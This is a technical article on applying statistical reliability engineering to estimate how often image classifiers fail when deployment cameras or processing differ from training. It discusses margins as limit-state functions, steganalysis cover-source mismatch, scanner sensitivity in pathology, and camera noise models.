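# Estimating how often a classifier fails when deployment data differ from its training data: methods from statistical reliability engineering

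## Reliability engineering, classifiers and mismatched data

Statistical reliability engineering is the study of how likely a system is to fail when the quantities that determine whether it fails are uncertain. An engineer does not know exactly how strong a beam is or how hard the wind will blow on it, so she describes both with probability distributions and computes the probability that the load exceeds the strength. In a typical use described by ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, a computer code calculates the stresses in a complex mechanical structure under random external conditions, and engineers need to estimate the probability of a failure that should be rare, for safety and certification.

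A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn from examples, which reach them through an acquisition chain. This chain is everything between the scene and the classifier's input: the sensor, its settings, the processing and the compression. The chain behind the training data (the training chain) often differs from the chain that supplies the data in use (the deployment chain). Someone who trains a network on one camera's pictures and then connects another camera is in much the same position as the engineer. The network has some strength, the new camera puts some load on it, and the test score from the old camera is not enough to determine how often the network will fail with the new one.

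### Load, strength and the limit state

The simplest model has two random quantities, the strength S of a component and the load L placed on it. *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (Shiha, 2026) gives the textbook definition of reliability as the probability that stress (another word for load) stays below strength, where the two are independent. The component fails when the difference g = S − L is zero or negative, so the failure probability is P(g ≤ 0).

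Real structures depend on many more quantities, such as wind, traffic, temperature and the quality of the steel. Collect them in a vector x with joint density f(x). A limit-state function g(x) is any function that is positive when the system works and zero or negative when it fails. The failure probability becomes the integral of the density over the region of failure:

p = P(g(X) ≤ 0) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

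Some authors use the opposite sign convention. Demange-Chryst (2024), in *VAE with weighted samples for AIS*, defines failure as an output exceeding a critical threshold, and the limit state as the surface where the output equals the threshold. He also treats the code that computes the output as a black box and measures a method's computation by the number of calls to that code. The same measure applies to neural networks, where each call is one pass of an input through the network.

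Engineers often report a reliability index, written β, instead of the probability of failure. To obtain it, they transform all the random variables into independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In these coordinates, called the standard normal space, the origin is the most likely point and probability density falls off equally in every direction. The point of the failure region nearest the origin, called the design point, is therefore the most likely failure point, and β is its distance from the origin. If the boundary of the failure region is flat, the axes can be rotated so that one is perpendicular to it. Failure then occurs when a single standard normal variable exceeds β, which has probability Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An index of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.023, and an index of 4 to about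 0.00003. When the boundary is curved, Φ(−β) is an approximation.

### The margin of a classifier

*Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees* (Sammut, 2025) represents a classifier as a function f from inputs x to labels 1 to K. Pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label follow a data distribution P, and an error occurs when f(x) differs from y. Here, P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the distribution of the deployment data.

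Most classifiers compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the decision is wrong when the margin is zero or less (counting ties as errors). The margin can therefore serve as a limit-state function. Suppose a photograph of a fox, processed by the training chain, scores 7 for "fox", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", which gives a margin of 4. The same fox processed by the deployment chain might score 5 for "fox" and 4 for "dog", which leaves a margin of 1. In structural terms, the input's strength is 4, its margin under the training chain, and the load is 3, the drop in margin caused by the deployment chain.

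The analogy with a beam is loose in one respect, because the load on a classifier can be negative. A better camera, for example, may make the fox easier to recognise. Strength and load are also hard to measure separately. Labelled pictures from the deployment chain alone are enough to measure only the margin that remains. Splitting that margin into strength and load requires recording the same scene through both chains, or simulating one of them.

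Not all published definitions use the true label. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) use the class that the network predicts for the clean input as the reference. Their function subtracts that class's score from the best rival score, so a value of zero or more means failure. The change of sign is harmless, but the change of reference class matters because an input that the network already misclassifies counts as a success as long as the network keeps giving the same wrong answer. A low failure probability therefore means that the network's decisions are stable, but they are correct only where the clean decision was correct.

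### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and the same example will return throughout. Over all the inputs that a classifier meets in use, let strength be normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.8, and load normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, the two being independent. The margin S − L is then normal too. Its mean is 4 − 1 = 3 and its variance is 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so

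β = (4 − 1)/√(0.64 + 0.36) = 3, and p = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135,

or about one error in 740 inputs.

The geometry gives the same answer. In standard normal coordinates u = (S − 4)/0.8 and v = (L − 1)/0.6, the margin is 3 + 0.8u − 0.6v. It is zero along a straight line whose nearest point to the origin is u = −2.4, v = 1.8, at distance 3. At that point, strength and load both equal 2.08. The most likely failure therefore combines a rather weak input with a rather heavy load, neither of which is extreme alone.

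The example's result depends on its assumptions. If strength and load have correlation ρ, the variance of the margin becomes 0.64 + 0.36 − 2ρ(0.8)(0.6), or 1 − 0.96ρ. A negative ρ means that weak inputs lose more than strong ones when the chain changes. This is plausible because blur may most affect small or dim objects that the network barely recognised.

| Case | Mean margin | Variance of margin | β | Failure probability |
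|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.00135 |
| Mean load of 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.023 |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 3 | 1.48 | 2.47 | 0.0068 |

Raising the average load by one unit multiplies the failure probability by 17. The correlation multiplies it by five without changing the average input or the average load. Anyone who measures strength and load separately and assumes they are independent, as in the textbook definition, would therefore miss this increase entirely.

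All of these are population failure probabilities, averaged over the inputs met in use. The local failure probability is for a single input, whose strength s is fixed while the load varies. In the independent case it is Φ(−(s − 1)/0.6), which is about 3 in 10 million for an average input (s = 4) and nearly 5 in 100 for a weak one (s = 2). Weak inputs dominate the population average. Tit and colleagues observe the same in networks, and note that plain simulation can estimate the population probability because a few fragile inputs keep it large, while the local probability can be far too small to estimate this way.

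The example makes the classifier look more reliable than a real one is likely to be. Under the training chain it would err less than once in a million inputs, since almost no strength falls below zero. A real classifier with 95% accuracy already has strengths of zero or less for 5% of its inputs under that chain. A single normal curve may describe such a classifier's strengths poorly, and analysts need to separate the failures that a new chain adds from those that were already there.

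### Three kinds of mismatch

Mismatch is any difference between P and Q. Different kinds of mismatch call for different models. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y), and mismatches are usually classified by which of these factors differ between P and Q.

- Mismatch in the inputs: Q(x) differs from P(x), while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Darker pictures of the same foxes and dogs are an example, so long as a given picture still means what it did. The statistical name is covariate shift.
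- Mismatch in the class frequencies: Q(y) differs from P(y), while the inputs within each class look as before. A camera moved from a park to a forest sees more foxes and fewer dogs. This is label shift, or prior shift.
- Mismatch in the relation of input to label: Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x), so that an identical input may now have another correct label. A factory that tightens its definition of a defect produces this without touching its cameras. It goes by the name of concept shift.

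A change in class frequencies affects strength. If a site has more of the classes that are hard for the network, and mean strength in the example drops from 4 to 3 with the same spread, the failure probability rises to 0.023. An extra unit of load produced the same figure, so an error count from the field cannot distinguish the two causes. A change in the relation between input and label has a more severe effect. When the correct label moves from the network's first choice to another class, a margin of 3 becomes −3 or lower, and the more confident the network was, the more negative the margin becomes. Adding simulated noise to the inputs would not reveal this change, however much is added.

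A new acquisition chain can change the relation between input and label as well as the inputs themselves, though it leaves the class frequencies unchanged if the scenes are the same. For example, if grey level 150 meant 60 °C on a thermal camera that watches machine bearings but means 80 °C on its replacement, the same grey image now comes from an overheated bearing. Blur has a similar effect when it erases the detail that distinguished two classes, because the same blurred image may then belong to either. Mismatch can also build up slowly with no change of equipment. LaBRI's *Maxime Fuccellaro's PhD Thesis* (2024), a supervisor's note on a thesis about model drift, describes input data that drift once a model is in production.

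### How the methods came to neural networks

Much of the work applying reliability engineering methods to neural networks was done in Rennes under SAIDA (Security of AI for Defense Applications). Teddy Furon headed SAIDA, a research chair at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The chair began in August 2020 with 590,440 euros for 48 months, according to *Security of AI for Defense Applications*, the project record of the French national research agency (ANR). The French defence procurement agency and several companies, including the electronics group Thales, supported it.

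The chair distinguishes reliability from security. A reliable system, according to the research team LinkMedia's own description in *SAIDA*, "maintains its good performance even under uncertainties"; a secure one resists attacks. In his slides on the chair, also titled *SAIDA*, Furon calls the first kind of disturbance innocuous and the second malicious, and warns that robustness gives a false sense of security. Furon (2026) still stressed the difference in a seminar talk, *Machine Learning and Security*. The difference matters mathematically because a failure probability presupposes that disturbances are drawn from a distribution without regard to whether they cause failure. An attacker does not draw at random and can go straight to a failure region whose probability is 10⁻³⁰. Everything that follows concerns reliability, and a good reliability figure is not evidence of security.

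The chair's descriptions do not mention acquisition mismatch by name. The nearest phrase in the ANR record refers to heterogeneous data from sources "varying in trust", which concerns how far the sources can be trusted more than which sensor was used. The slides list radar, sonar and infrared data as topics of the funding call, not as aims of the chair. The term "uncertainties" is broad enough to include a change of sensor, but the text is no more specific than that.

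Karim Tit worked on the reliability strand as a doctoral student supervised by Furon and the mathematician Mathias Rousset. He was employed at Thales Land and Air Systems from February 2021 to January 2024, alongside the doctorate, according to *Karim Tit CV*. His thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), aimed to assess and improve the robustness of deep networks in uncommon but critical situations, and to develop statistical methods specifically for such networks. One key result he names is an algorithm that makes importance sampling, a way of simulating rare failures more often and correcting for it, easier to apply to differentiable classifiers. He also reports how badly traditional methods perform on very high-dimensional data. Researchers outside Rennes also had the idea of applying reliability methods to networks. Tit and colleagues recount that Webb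 and colleagues measured a network's local robustness by its probability of failure in 2019.

Very little published work applies these methods to a real change of acquisition chain. The 2023 paper by Tit and colleagues opens by noting that data captured by a sensor then undergo quantisation or compression, and that a camera at night needs a higher ISO setting, which produces more noise. But it models these effects as a random error vector added to one clean input. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, likewise test whether the local failure probability is below a critical level. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers the probability that random perturbation changes how a small network classifies one image from MNIST, a standard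 collection of handwritten digits. *SCARCE* (2026) also perturbs MNIST digits, a million times each. Thales has published code for such estimates, and its Ecosyste.ms directory entry, *statistical-reliability-ml*, gives the code's purpose as estimating failure "under noisy inputs".

Results on noise may not carry over well to a new camera, as the example of a linear classifier shows. Its margin is w·x + b for an image x of d pixels. Adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel changes the margin by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, because most of the noise cancels out. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d. A fixed disturbance of that length pointing directly against w would lower the margin by σ√d‖w‖, which is √d times as much, or 28 times as much for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. Tit and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence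 of a ratio of this order between random and adversarial disturbances in neural networks too.

A change of gain, blur or compression lies between these extremes. It isn't designed to fool the classifier, but it alters neighbouring pixels together and alters every image in a similar way, so its effects may not cancel out. Its mean load can therefore be well above zero, as in the invented example and unlike pixel noise on a linear classifier. Where a particular change falls between the extremes has to be measured.

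## How much a change of acquisition chain costs a classifier

The most direct way to measure the effect of a new acquisition chain is to run the classifier on labelled images from the deployment chain and compare its error rate with the rate on images from the training chain, which requires no model of either chain. The most systematic work of this kind comes from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. Steganalysis researchers have changed the sensor, its settings and the processing more or less one at a time, using real cameras and software, whereas most reliability studies of networks add random noise to single inputs. They call the problem of differing training and deployment chains cover-source mismatch. A cover is an image before anyone hides a message in it, a stego image is the same image afterwards, and the cover source is the acquisition chain that produced the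 cover.

### Why a weak signal makes steganalysis so sensitive

To hide a message in a JPEG file, a program slightly changes some of the coefficients that encode the picture, without visibly altering it. A detector must pick up the resulting slight change in the image's noise, but every stage of the acquisition chain also shapes that noise. Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, review 102 papers on the subject and explain that hiding a message often changes an image's statistics less than changing the source does. In one of their examples, three programs converted the same raw files, whose only disturbance was independent random noise. The correlation between two of the resulting coefficients was almost opposite from one program to another.

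Suppose a detector computes a score that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for covers and mean 2 for stego images, and raises an alarm when the score is above 1. Each kind of image then has an error rate of Φ(−1), or 16%. If a new chain adds 2 to every score, the false-alarm rate rises to 84%, the detector misses almost no stego images, and the average of the two error rates is 42%. If the means were 8 apart, with the threshold halfway between them, the same chain would raise the average error only from 0.003% to about 1.1%. The load on the covers is 2 in both cases, but their average strength, which is the distance from their mean score to the threshold before the change, is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

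### Source difficulty and source inconsistency

A detector's error rate on images from a new acquisition chain reflects both the change of chain and the difficulty of the new images, because some chains produce images that are hard for any detector. Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues (2020) therefore defined two measures in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis*. The notation e(A→B) means the error of a detector trained on source A and tested on source B.

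- Source difficulty is e(B→B), the error on B when the training images also come from B.
- Source inconsistency is e(A→B) − e(B→B), the extra error on B when the training images come from A.

Their detectors combined hand-designed image statistics with older kinds of classifier. Neural networks later replaced these detectors and seemed as if they might cope better with variety. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, repeated the experiment with EfficientNet-b3, an image-recognition network. For each source they took 10,000 greyscale JPEG covers and 10,000 stego counterparts, trained on 70% and tested on the rest. They kept the hiding method (J-UNIWARD) and the amount of hidden data the same throughout. They measured error as the average of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates, so guessing scores 50%.

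One pair of sources from an iPad Pro shows the subtraction. Both had the same camera, sensitivity setting and scenes, but used different software to turn raw sensor data into pictures. The software differed mainly in demosaicking, the step that fills in the colours each pixel did not record. One source used a simple bilinear method and the other an advanced method called Amaze.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Source difficulty | Source inconsistency |
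|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Amaze | 42.6% | 10.2% | 32.4 points |
| Amaze | Bilinear | 14.7% | 0.3% | 14.4 points |

Someone who tested the bilinear detector only on its own source would measure an error of 0.3%, but in use on Amaze images the error would be 42.6%. Of the 42.3-point difference, 9.9 points arise because Amaze images are harder even for a detector trained on them. The other 32.4 points come from training on the wrong source, and retraining on Amaze images could remove only these. The two rows also show that inconsistency depends on direction, so a measurement for training on A and testing on B cannot replace one for training on B and testing on A.

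The terms are not standardized. Mallet and colleagues use "inconsistency" for the whole mismatched error, 42.6% here, and "regret" for the difference of 32.4 percentage points. The 2020 meaning applies below.

These figures may understate the damage in use, because Giboulot and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest error on each test set. In the invented example, moving the threshold from 1 to 3 would bring the error back to 16%, so the measured inconsistency would be zero. But choosing that threshold requires labelled images from the new chain. A detector that keeps its old threshold does no better than the published figure and may do far worse.

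### Sensor, settings, processing and content

The 2022 experiments varied four factors. The figures below are unweighted means of the published inconsistencies, in percentage points, over all ordered pairs of sources. They leave out one harsh sharpening setting, on which the network usually failed to learn.

| What changed | Camera | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, and ISO with it | Five models | 1.1 to 27.9 | 12.8 |
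| ISO only | Leica M9 | −1.8 to 9.7 | 5.1 |
| Processing only | iPad, HTC phone, Canon, Lumix | 2.6 to 48.5 | 23.0 |
| Processing only | Nikon D610 | 0.3 to 20.9 | 4.8 |
| Content only | Sony Alpha 7 | 1.3 to 12.5 | 7.9 |

The camera comparison mixed the effect of ISO, a camera's sensitivity setting, with that of the sensor, because the Canon pictures were taken at ISO 1600 and the others at 200 or less. In the Leica experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of ISO by photographing the same scenes at each setting. To measure the effect of image content, they trained on smooth images and tested on textured ones, or the reverse, which is a harsher contrast than most users would meet.

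Giboulot and colleagues conclude that processing has the largest effect, as they had found with the older detectors. The effect is large on most of their cameras. On the Canon, a network trained on strongly denoised images did no better than guessing on images from another demosaicking method, though the scenes and the sensor were the same. The Nikon is an exception that they don't mention in their conclusion. It was the best camera of the five, with almost noiseless images at ISO 100, and changing its processing harmed the classifier less on average than changing the camera did. A plausible reason is that processing does harm by reshaping noise, and the Nikon's images had little noise to reshape.

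The Nikon results also show that a good test score can be misleading. The Nikon had the lowest source difficulty of the five cameras, at 1.6%, but a network trained on its images had 16 to 28 points more error on the other four.

The 2022 study did not vary compression. The best source on that is the 2024 review, which pooled results from five papers and found that JPEG compression was the most damaging step and that later steps tended to matter more. In a well-known case, the organisers of BOSS, a 2010 steganalysis contest, put pictures from an unfamiliar camera into the test set, and every competitor did much worse on them. Those pictures had also been JPEG-compressed twice, so the camera may not have been the main cause. Among camera settings, the review reports a moderate effect of ISO and low effects of aperture and exposure time.

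The ranking of steps deserves some caution. To pool papers with different set-ups, Mallet and colleagues divided each inconsistency by the source difficulty, and this ratio becomes very large when the difficulty is close to zero. In the iPad example, the ratio is 32.4/10.2, or about 3, when the bilinear detector is tested on Amaze images, and 14.4/0.3, or 48, for the Amaze detector on bilinear images, so the larger loss has the smaller ratio. The reviewers attribute the high rank of colour processing partly to unusually low error rates in one study. They also list the combined effect of several changes as an open question, and replacing one camera with another usually changes several steps at once.

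Comparing the two sets of images without labels, for example by the distance between their average features, would take less work, but the review found no distance that reliably predicts the loss. Many commonly used distances are symmetric, so they give the same value for both rows of the iPad table.

### Recognising objects

Steganalysis may be a special case. Mallet and colleagues argue that acquisition has a limited effect on tasks that depend on what a picture shows, because the pattern of interest is much stronger. Two recent studies allow a partial check of this claim.

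Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, photographed 100 simple scenes of everyday objects with one Canon camera, under bright and dim light and more than 700 combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO. They tested 23 classifiers. Only two matched their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and the rest fell short by 10 to 50%. Much of this shortfall, which looks as bad as the one in steganalysis, comes from pictures that were nearly black or nearly white. On well-exposed pictures, eight of the ten best classifiers equalled or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy. The average over all settings is a poor guide to ordinary use, since cameras on automatic settings took 50 to 80% of the pictures in common datasets. ImageNet is also an imperfect baseline, because the phones it shows are mostly models from before 2009, and several classifiers failed on modern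 phones for reasons unrelated to the camera.

Different camera settings can let in the same amount of light and give pictures that look essentially alike. In the same study, even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers on nearly 10% of groups of such pictures, and some others on over 20%. A group counted as inconsistent when the standard deviation of its score exceeded the mean. If a picture scores 1 when classified correctly and 0 otherwise, this happens only when fewer than half the answers in the group are right, so groups with an occasional error do not count. Invisible changes in acquisition therefore affect object classifiers too, though the effect on the best of them is far smaller than the typical loss in steganalysis.

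Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, found much larger effects from changes in printing and photography that most people would consider incidental. They started from ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a benchmark made by printing ImageNet pictures and photographing the prints under controlled light. They reprinted 20 of the pictures and photographed them in four ways, with the same lamp settings and automatic exposure. Averaged over 12 classifier configurations, accuracy was 28.4% on the benchmark's own photographs of those 20 pictures. On the new photographs, it was 53.9% with small prints, 60.9% with small prints and camera zoom, 86.3% with larger prints, and 87.6% with larger prints and zoom.

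With only 20 pictures, each accounts for 5 points. Still, the gap between small and large prints is equivalent to more than six pictures, with the scenes and classifiers unchanged. The comparison with the original benchmark is less controlled because its camera and lighting differed, and its automatic exposures were visibly darker and blurrier. A comparison of remedies on one acquisition chain may not hold on another. Lens, which selects the exposure by the classifier's confidence, beat automatic exposure by 20.6 points on the original photographs but lost to it slightly in all four new set-ups.

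Neither study trained a classifier on the new pictures, so neither can separate difficulty from inconsistency. Dark, blurred or tiny pictures have lost detail that no training would restore, so difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the drop in performance. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also used only one camera, and they say they could not test the effect of sensor type.

### Reading tissue on different scanners

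A pathology laboratory can scan one glass slide on several scanners, which gives a real change of device with the scene held fixed. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners. They used five large pretrained networks to predict whether each tumour carried a mutation in the EGFR gene. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the output scores across scanners by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the network.

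The inverse of this ratio is a local reliability index, β. If a specimen's score is normally distributed across scanners and the decision changes at zero, β is the mean score divided by its standard deviation. A ratio of 0.32 gives a β of 3.1 and a 0.1% chance that a random scanner reverses the decision, while a ratio of 0.45 gives 2.2 and 1.3%. Specimens vary widely around the average, and those with scores near zero can flip easily. The index measures only how stable the decision is, whether or not it is correct. Carloni and colleagues report one overall accuracy measure for each network, with no breakdown by scanner, so the loss of accuracy from changing scanners remains unknown.

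Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned each of 480 tissue regions on five devices and had a network outline the cancer in each scan. They scored the overlap between outlines of the same region from different devices, with 100 meaning identical. The baseline network, trained on images from two of the devices, averaged 84.9 over all pairs of devices and 75.6 for the worst pair. The worst-pair score was lower than the network's overlap with human annotations on a separate test set, which was 80.0.

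Their data also show that differences between scanners are easier to see when the same scene is recorded through both chains. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colours and network features of all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that they looked equivalent. After they subtracted the values for the same tissue on a reference scanner, the devices separated clearly in the features, and all but one did so in the colours. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in one pathology network, where changing the scanner shifted the features of all the images by nearly the same offset. If the last stage of a classifier is linear, a constant offset changes every specimen's score by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of specimens, but a fixed threshold may now be in the wrong place.

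Paired images also make the estimated change in accuracy more precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gets 360 of 400 scenes right through the training chain. Through the deployment chain, it gets 40 of those wrong but 12 of the other scenes right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. The standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 points if the two sets had shown unrelated scenes. At least 52 decisions changed, or 13% of the total, which is nearly twice the loss of accuracy. True labels are therefore needed to work out the loss of accuracy from the disagreement between the two chains.

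## Defining failure and modelling the deployment chain

Every failure probability that follows depends on what counts as a failure and which pictures the deployment chain is likely to deliver. A mistake in either carries through to the result, however precise the computation. Let r be a record of the scene before processing, ideally the raw sensor data. Let z be the chain variables, such as gain, noise, blur and compression quality, and let h(r, z) be the picture the chain makes from r under those conditions. The limit-state function maps r and z to the margin of that picture.

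### Margins for two classes and for many

If the classifier gives class k the score s_k, and y is the true class, the margin is

g(r, z) = s_y(h(r, z)) − max s_k(h(r, z)), with the maximum over all k other than y.

With two classes, this is the difference between two scores. A detector usually has a single score and a threshold t, so the margin is t minus the score for inputs that should not raise an alarm, and the score minus t for inputs that should. False alarms and misses need separate failure probabilities because a change of chain can reduce one while increasing the other. The earlier steganalysis detector had mean scores of 0 for covers and 2 for stego images, and a threshold of 1. Suppose a new chain subtracts 2 from every score, and one image in 1,000 contains a message. The false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 0.13%, but the detector misses 84% of the messages. Its overall error rate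 also falls, to 0.22%, even though the detector is now nearly useless.

With many classes, the margin is the smallest of the pairwise margins s_y − s_k, and the classifier fails if any other class's score reaches that of the true class. The failure probability is therefore at least the largest of the probabilities for the individual wrong classes and at most their sum. Suppose blur can cause a fox to be classified as a "dog", and a colour shift can cause it to be classified as a "cat", each with β = 3. The total failure probability is then between 0.00135 and 0.0027, so an analyst who found only the "dog" failure could underestimate it by a factor of two. With 1,000 classes, the factor could be much larger.

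Some misclassifications don't matter. If a user only needs to know that an animal is a dog, the first term can be the highest score among the dog breeds, and the maximum can run over the non-dog classes.

Tit and colleagues allow the margin to be computed from either raw scores or predicted probabilities. Both give the same failure probability because the margin's sign is the same, but predicted probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. The fox that scored 7 against 3 and 1 has a margin of 4 in raw scores and 0.96 in probabilities. If its score rose to 10, the margins would be 7 and 0.998. Raw scores therefore make it easier to see how close the classifier is to failing.

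### One picture, one camera, all pictures

The local failure probability holds r fixed, and the population failure probability averages over r. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) estimates the local probability for single images from MNIST and two datasets of small colour images, with uniform noise added to every pixel. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) define a population measure using a distribution of random corruptions around each input. Both papers study artificial corruption, but the definitions also apply to a change of camera.

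In practice, an analyst can compute the local probability for each scene in a labelled sample and average the results, provided the sample follows the operational profile (how likely each kind of input is in use). The invented example simplifies this by summarising all the scenes in one random strength.

In a real chain, photon noise changes with every picture, but the sharpness of a lens stays much the same for years. Suppose one camera in 100 has a badly focused lens and fails on half its pictures, while the others fail on 0.1%. The fleet's average failure probability is 0.6%, but no camera in it has that failure probability. Someone who buys a single camera needs to know the distribution of failure probabilities across cameras as well as the average.

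### When the new chain destroys the evidence for the label

A photo taken of a fox at night may be completely black. The label "fox" is still true of the scene, but nothing in the photo supports it, so a classifier can be right only by chance.

If people rely on the system to notice foxes, a black picture taken when a fox was present should keep the label "fox", and it counts as a failure of the camera and classifier together. If the purpose is to choose between classifiers or decide whether to retrain one, unreadable pictures are better counted separately. Suppose 30 of 1,000 pictures are unreadable, and the classifier gets 20 of those wrong and 10 of the other 970. The system's failure rate is 3%, but the classifier's error rate on readable pictures is about 1%, and retraining can do little about the 20 failures on unreadable ones. Discarding the unreadable pictures, or restricting the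 chain variables to mild values so that such pictures never arise, would leave two thirds of the failures out of the count.

It is hard to decide which pictures are unreadable. People who have not seen the originals can try to label the degraded pictures, but a network may use detail that people cannot see. Processing can also hide information that the sensor recorded. In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated robot tasks in which a network turns pictures and a written instruction into movements. In extremely low light, one network succeeded in 3.6% of attempts with standard image processing and in 38.7% with processing trained for that network. The network stayed the same, so the dark recordings contained information that the standard processing had made unusable, although some of the improvement may come from the new processing's use of six successive frames to reduce noise.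 An analyst should check the raw data before concluding that the information is gone.

Other labels describe the picture more than the scene. If a factory defines a defect as a scratch at least five pixels wide, a camera with half the resolution changes which scratches qualify, and the analyst has to relabel the parts from the new pictures. In the earlier bearing example, a label based on grey level would be wrong on the new thermal camera, while one based on a separate temperature measurement would still be right.

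### A camera model, from light to file

The lens and any movement blur the image before the sensor records it. In each pixel, the light then releases electrons. If the average number is n, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance is also n. Reading out the pixel adds noise with a standard deviation of σ electrons, and the camera multiplies the result by a gain G. The recorded value, measured above the sensor's constant offset, has mean x = Gn and variance

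G²n + G²σ² = ax + b, where a = G and b = G²σ².

For example, take a gain of 1, read noise of 3 electrons and an average of 100 electrons. The pixel value has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √109, or 10.4. In a quarter of the light, the camera needs a gain of 4 to keep the picture equally bright. The mean is still 100, but the variance is now 4 × 100 + 16 × 9 = 544, and the standard deviation is 23.3. Light, gain and noise therefore vary together, and a simulation that draws them independently will include combinations that the camera would never produce.

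The camera's software then turns the raw values into a picture. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, write this processing as seven functions applied in turn:

1. Subtract the black level, the constant offset that the sensor records even in darkness.
2. Demosaic, to fill in the missing colours.
3. Multiply each colour channel by a constant to correct the white balance.
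4. Mix the channels with a 3 × 3 matrix to correct the colours.
5. Sharpen.
6. Remove noise, with either a slight Gaussian blur or the median of neighbouring pixels.
7. Clip the values to between 0 and 1 and raise them to the power 1/γ, usually with γ = 2.2, which brightens the shadows.

Many cameras then apply JPEG compression, which Oala and colleagues leave out. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequency coefficients and rounds them, more coarsely at lower quality settings.

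### Why independent pixel noise is a poor substitute

Most reliability experiments on neural networks skip these steps and add noise directly to the final image. Tit and colleagues use Gaussian and uniform noise, and the Thales software offers the same kinds, according to its Ecosyste.ms entry.

The noise tests in Common Corruptions, a popular benchmark of artificially damaged pictures, work in a similar way. *ConwayNet* (2026) gives their formulas. One test adds Gaussian noise, one imitates photon noise by drawing Poisson counts, and one turns a random fraction of the values black or white. All three treat each colour value of each pixel independently. The Poisson test uses the right kind of noise for a sensor, because the variance is proportional to brightness, but applies it after the processing instead of before.

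The order matters because processing changes both the size and the pattern of the noise. With γ = 2.2, the last of the seven steps multiplies small errors by 5.6 where the picture is at 1% of full brightness, and by 0.66 where it is at 50%. Demosaicing makes neighbouring errors similar. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of its four green neighbours. If the neighbours' errors are independent, the error of the new value has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. One of the sharpening filters used by Oala and colleagues multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours. It would multiply the standard deviation of independent noise by √29, or 5.4, and give adjacent pixels a correlation of −0.34.

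Correlation between pixel errors can greatly change how often a linear classifier fails. If the classifier gives equal weight to four adjacent pixels, each with an error of standard deviation σ, the sum of the errors has standard deviation 2σ when they are independent and 4σ when they are identical. If errors were identical within every such group across the image, the standard deviation of the margin would double. For a margin with mean 3, an increase in standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the probability of a negative margin from 0.00135 to 0.067, a factor of about 50. A classifier that subtracts adjacent pixels from one another would instead benefit from identical errors, because they cancel out. Testing with independent noise of the right strength can therefore give a failure probability that is too low or too high.

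Pixel noise also makes the calculation very large. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with its own random error. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* states that its method cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet. A camera model, by contrast, may need only five or ten chain variables.

Sensor noise differs from pixel to pixel, so the margin varies even when the chain variables z are fixed. If this variation is roughly normal, with mean m(z) and standard deviation s(z), the analyst can write the margin as m(z) + s(z)u, where u is one extra standard normal variable that replaces all the pixel errors. Simulating the noise a few hundred times at several settings is enough to estimate m and s, but not to show that the variation is still normal far out in the tails, where rare failures occur.

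### Experiments with simulated chains

Oala and colleagues tested how much the choice between a camera model and artificial damage affects the conclusions. They recorded raw microscope images of blood cells and raw drone images of cars. They processed each recording into 12 versions by combining three demosaicing methods, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods, with everything else fixed. They then trained a separate network on each version and tested it on all 12. The microscope networks classified white blood cells by type, and the drone networks outlined cars. For comparison, they tested the same networks on Common Corruptions at medium severity, leaving out effects unrelated to image processing, such as fog and snow.

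| Task | Same processing | Other processing | Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (accuracy) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cars (overlap with the true outline) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

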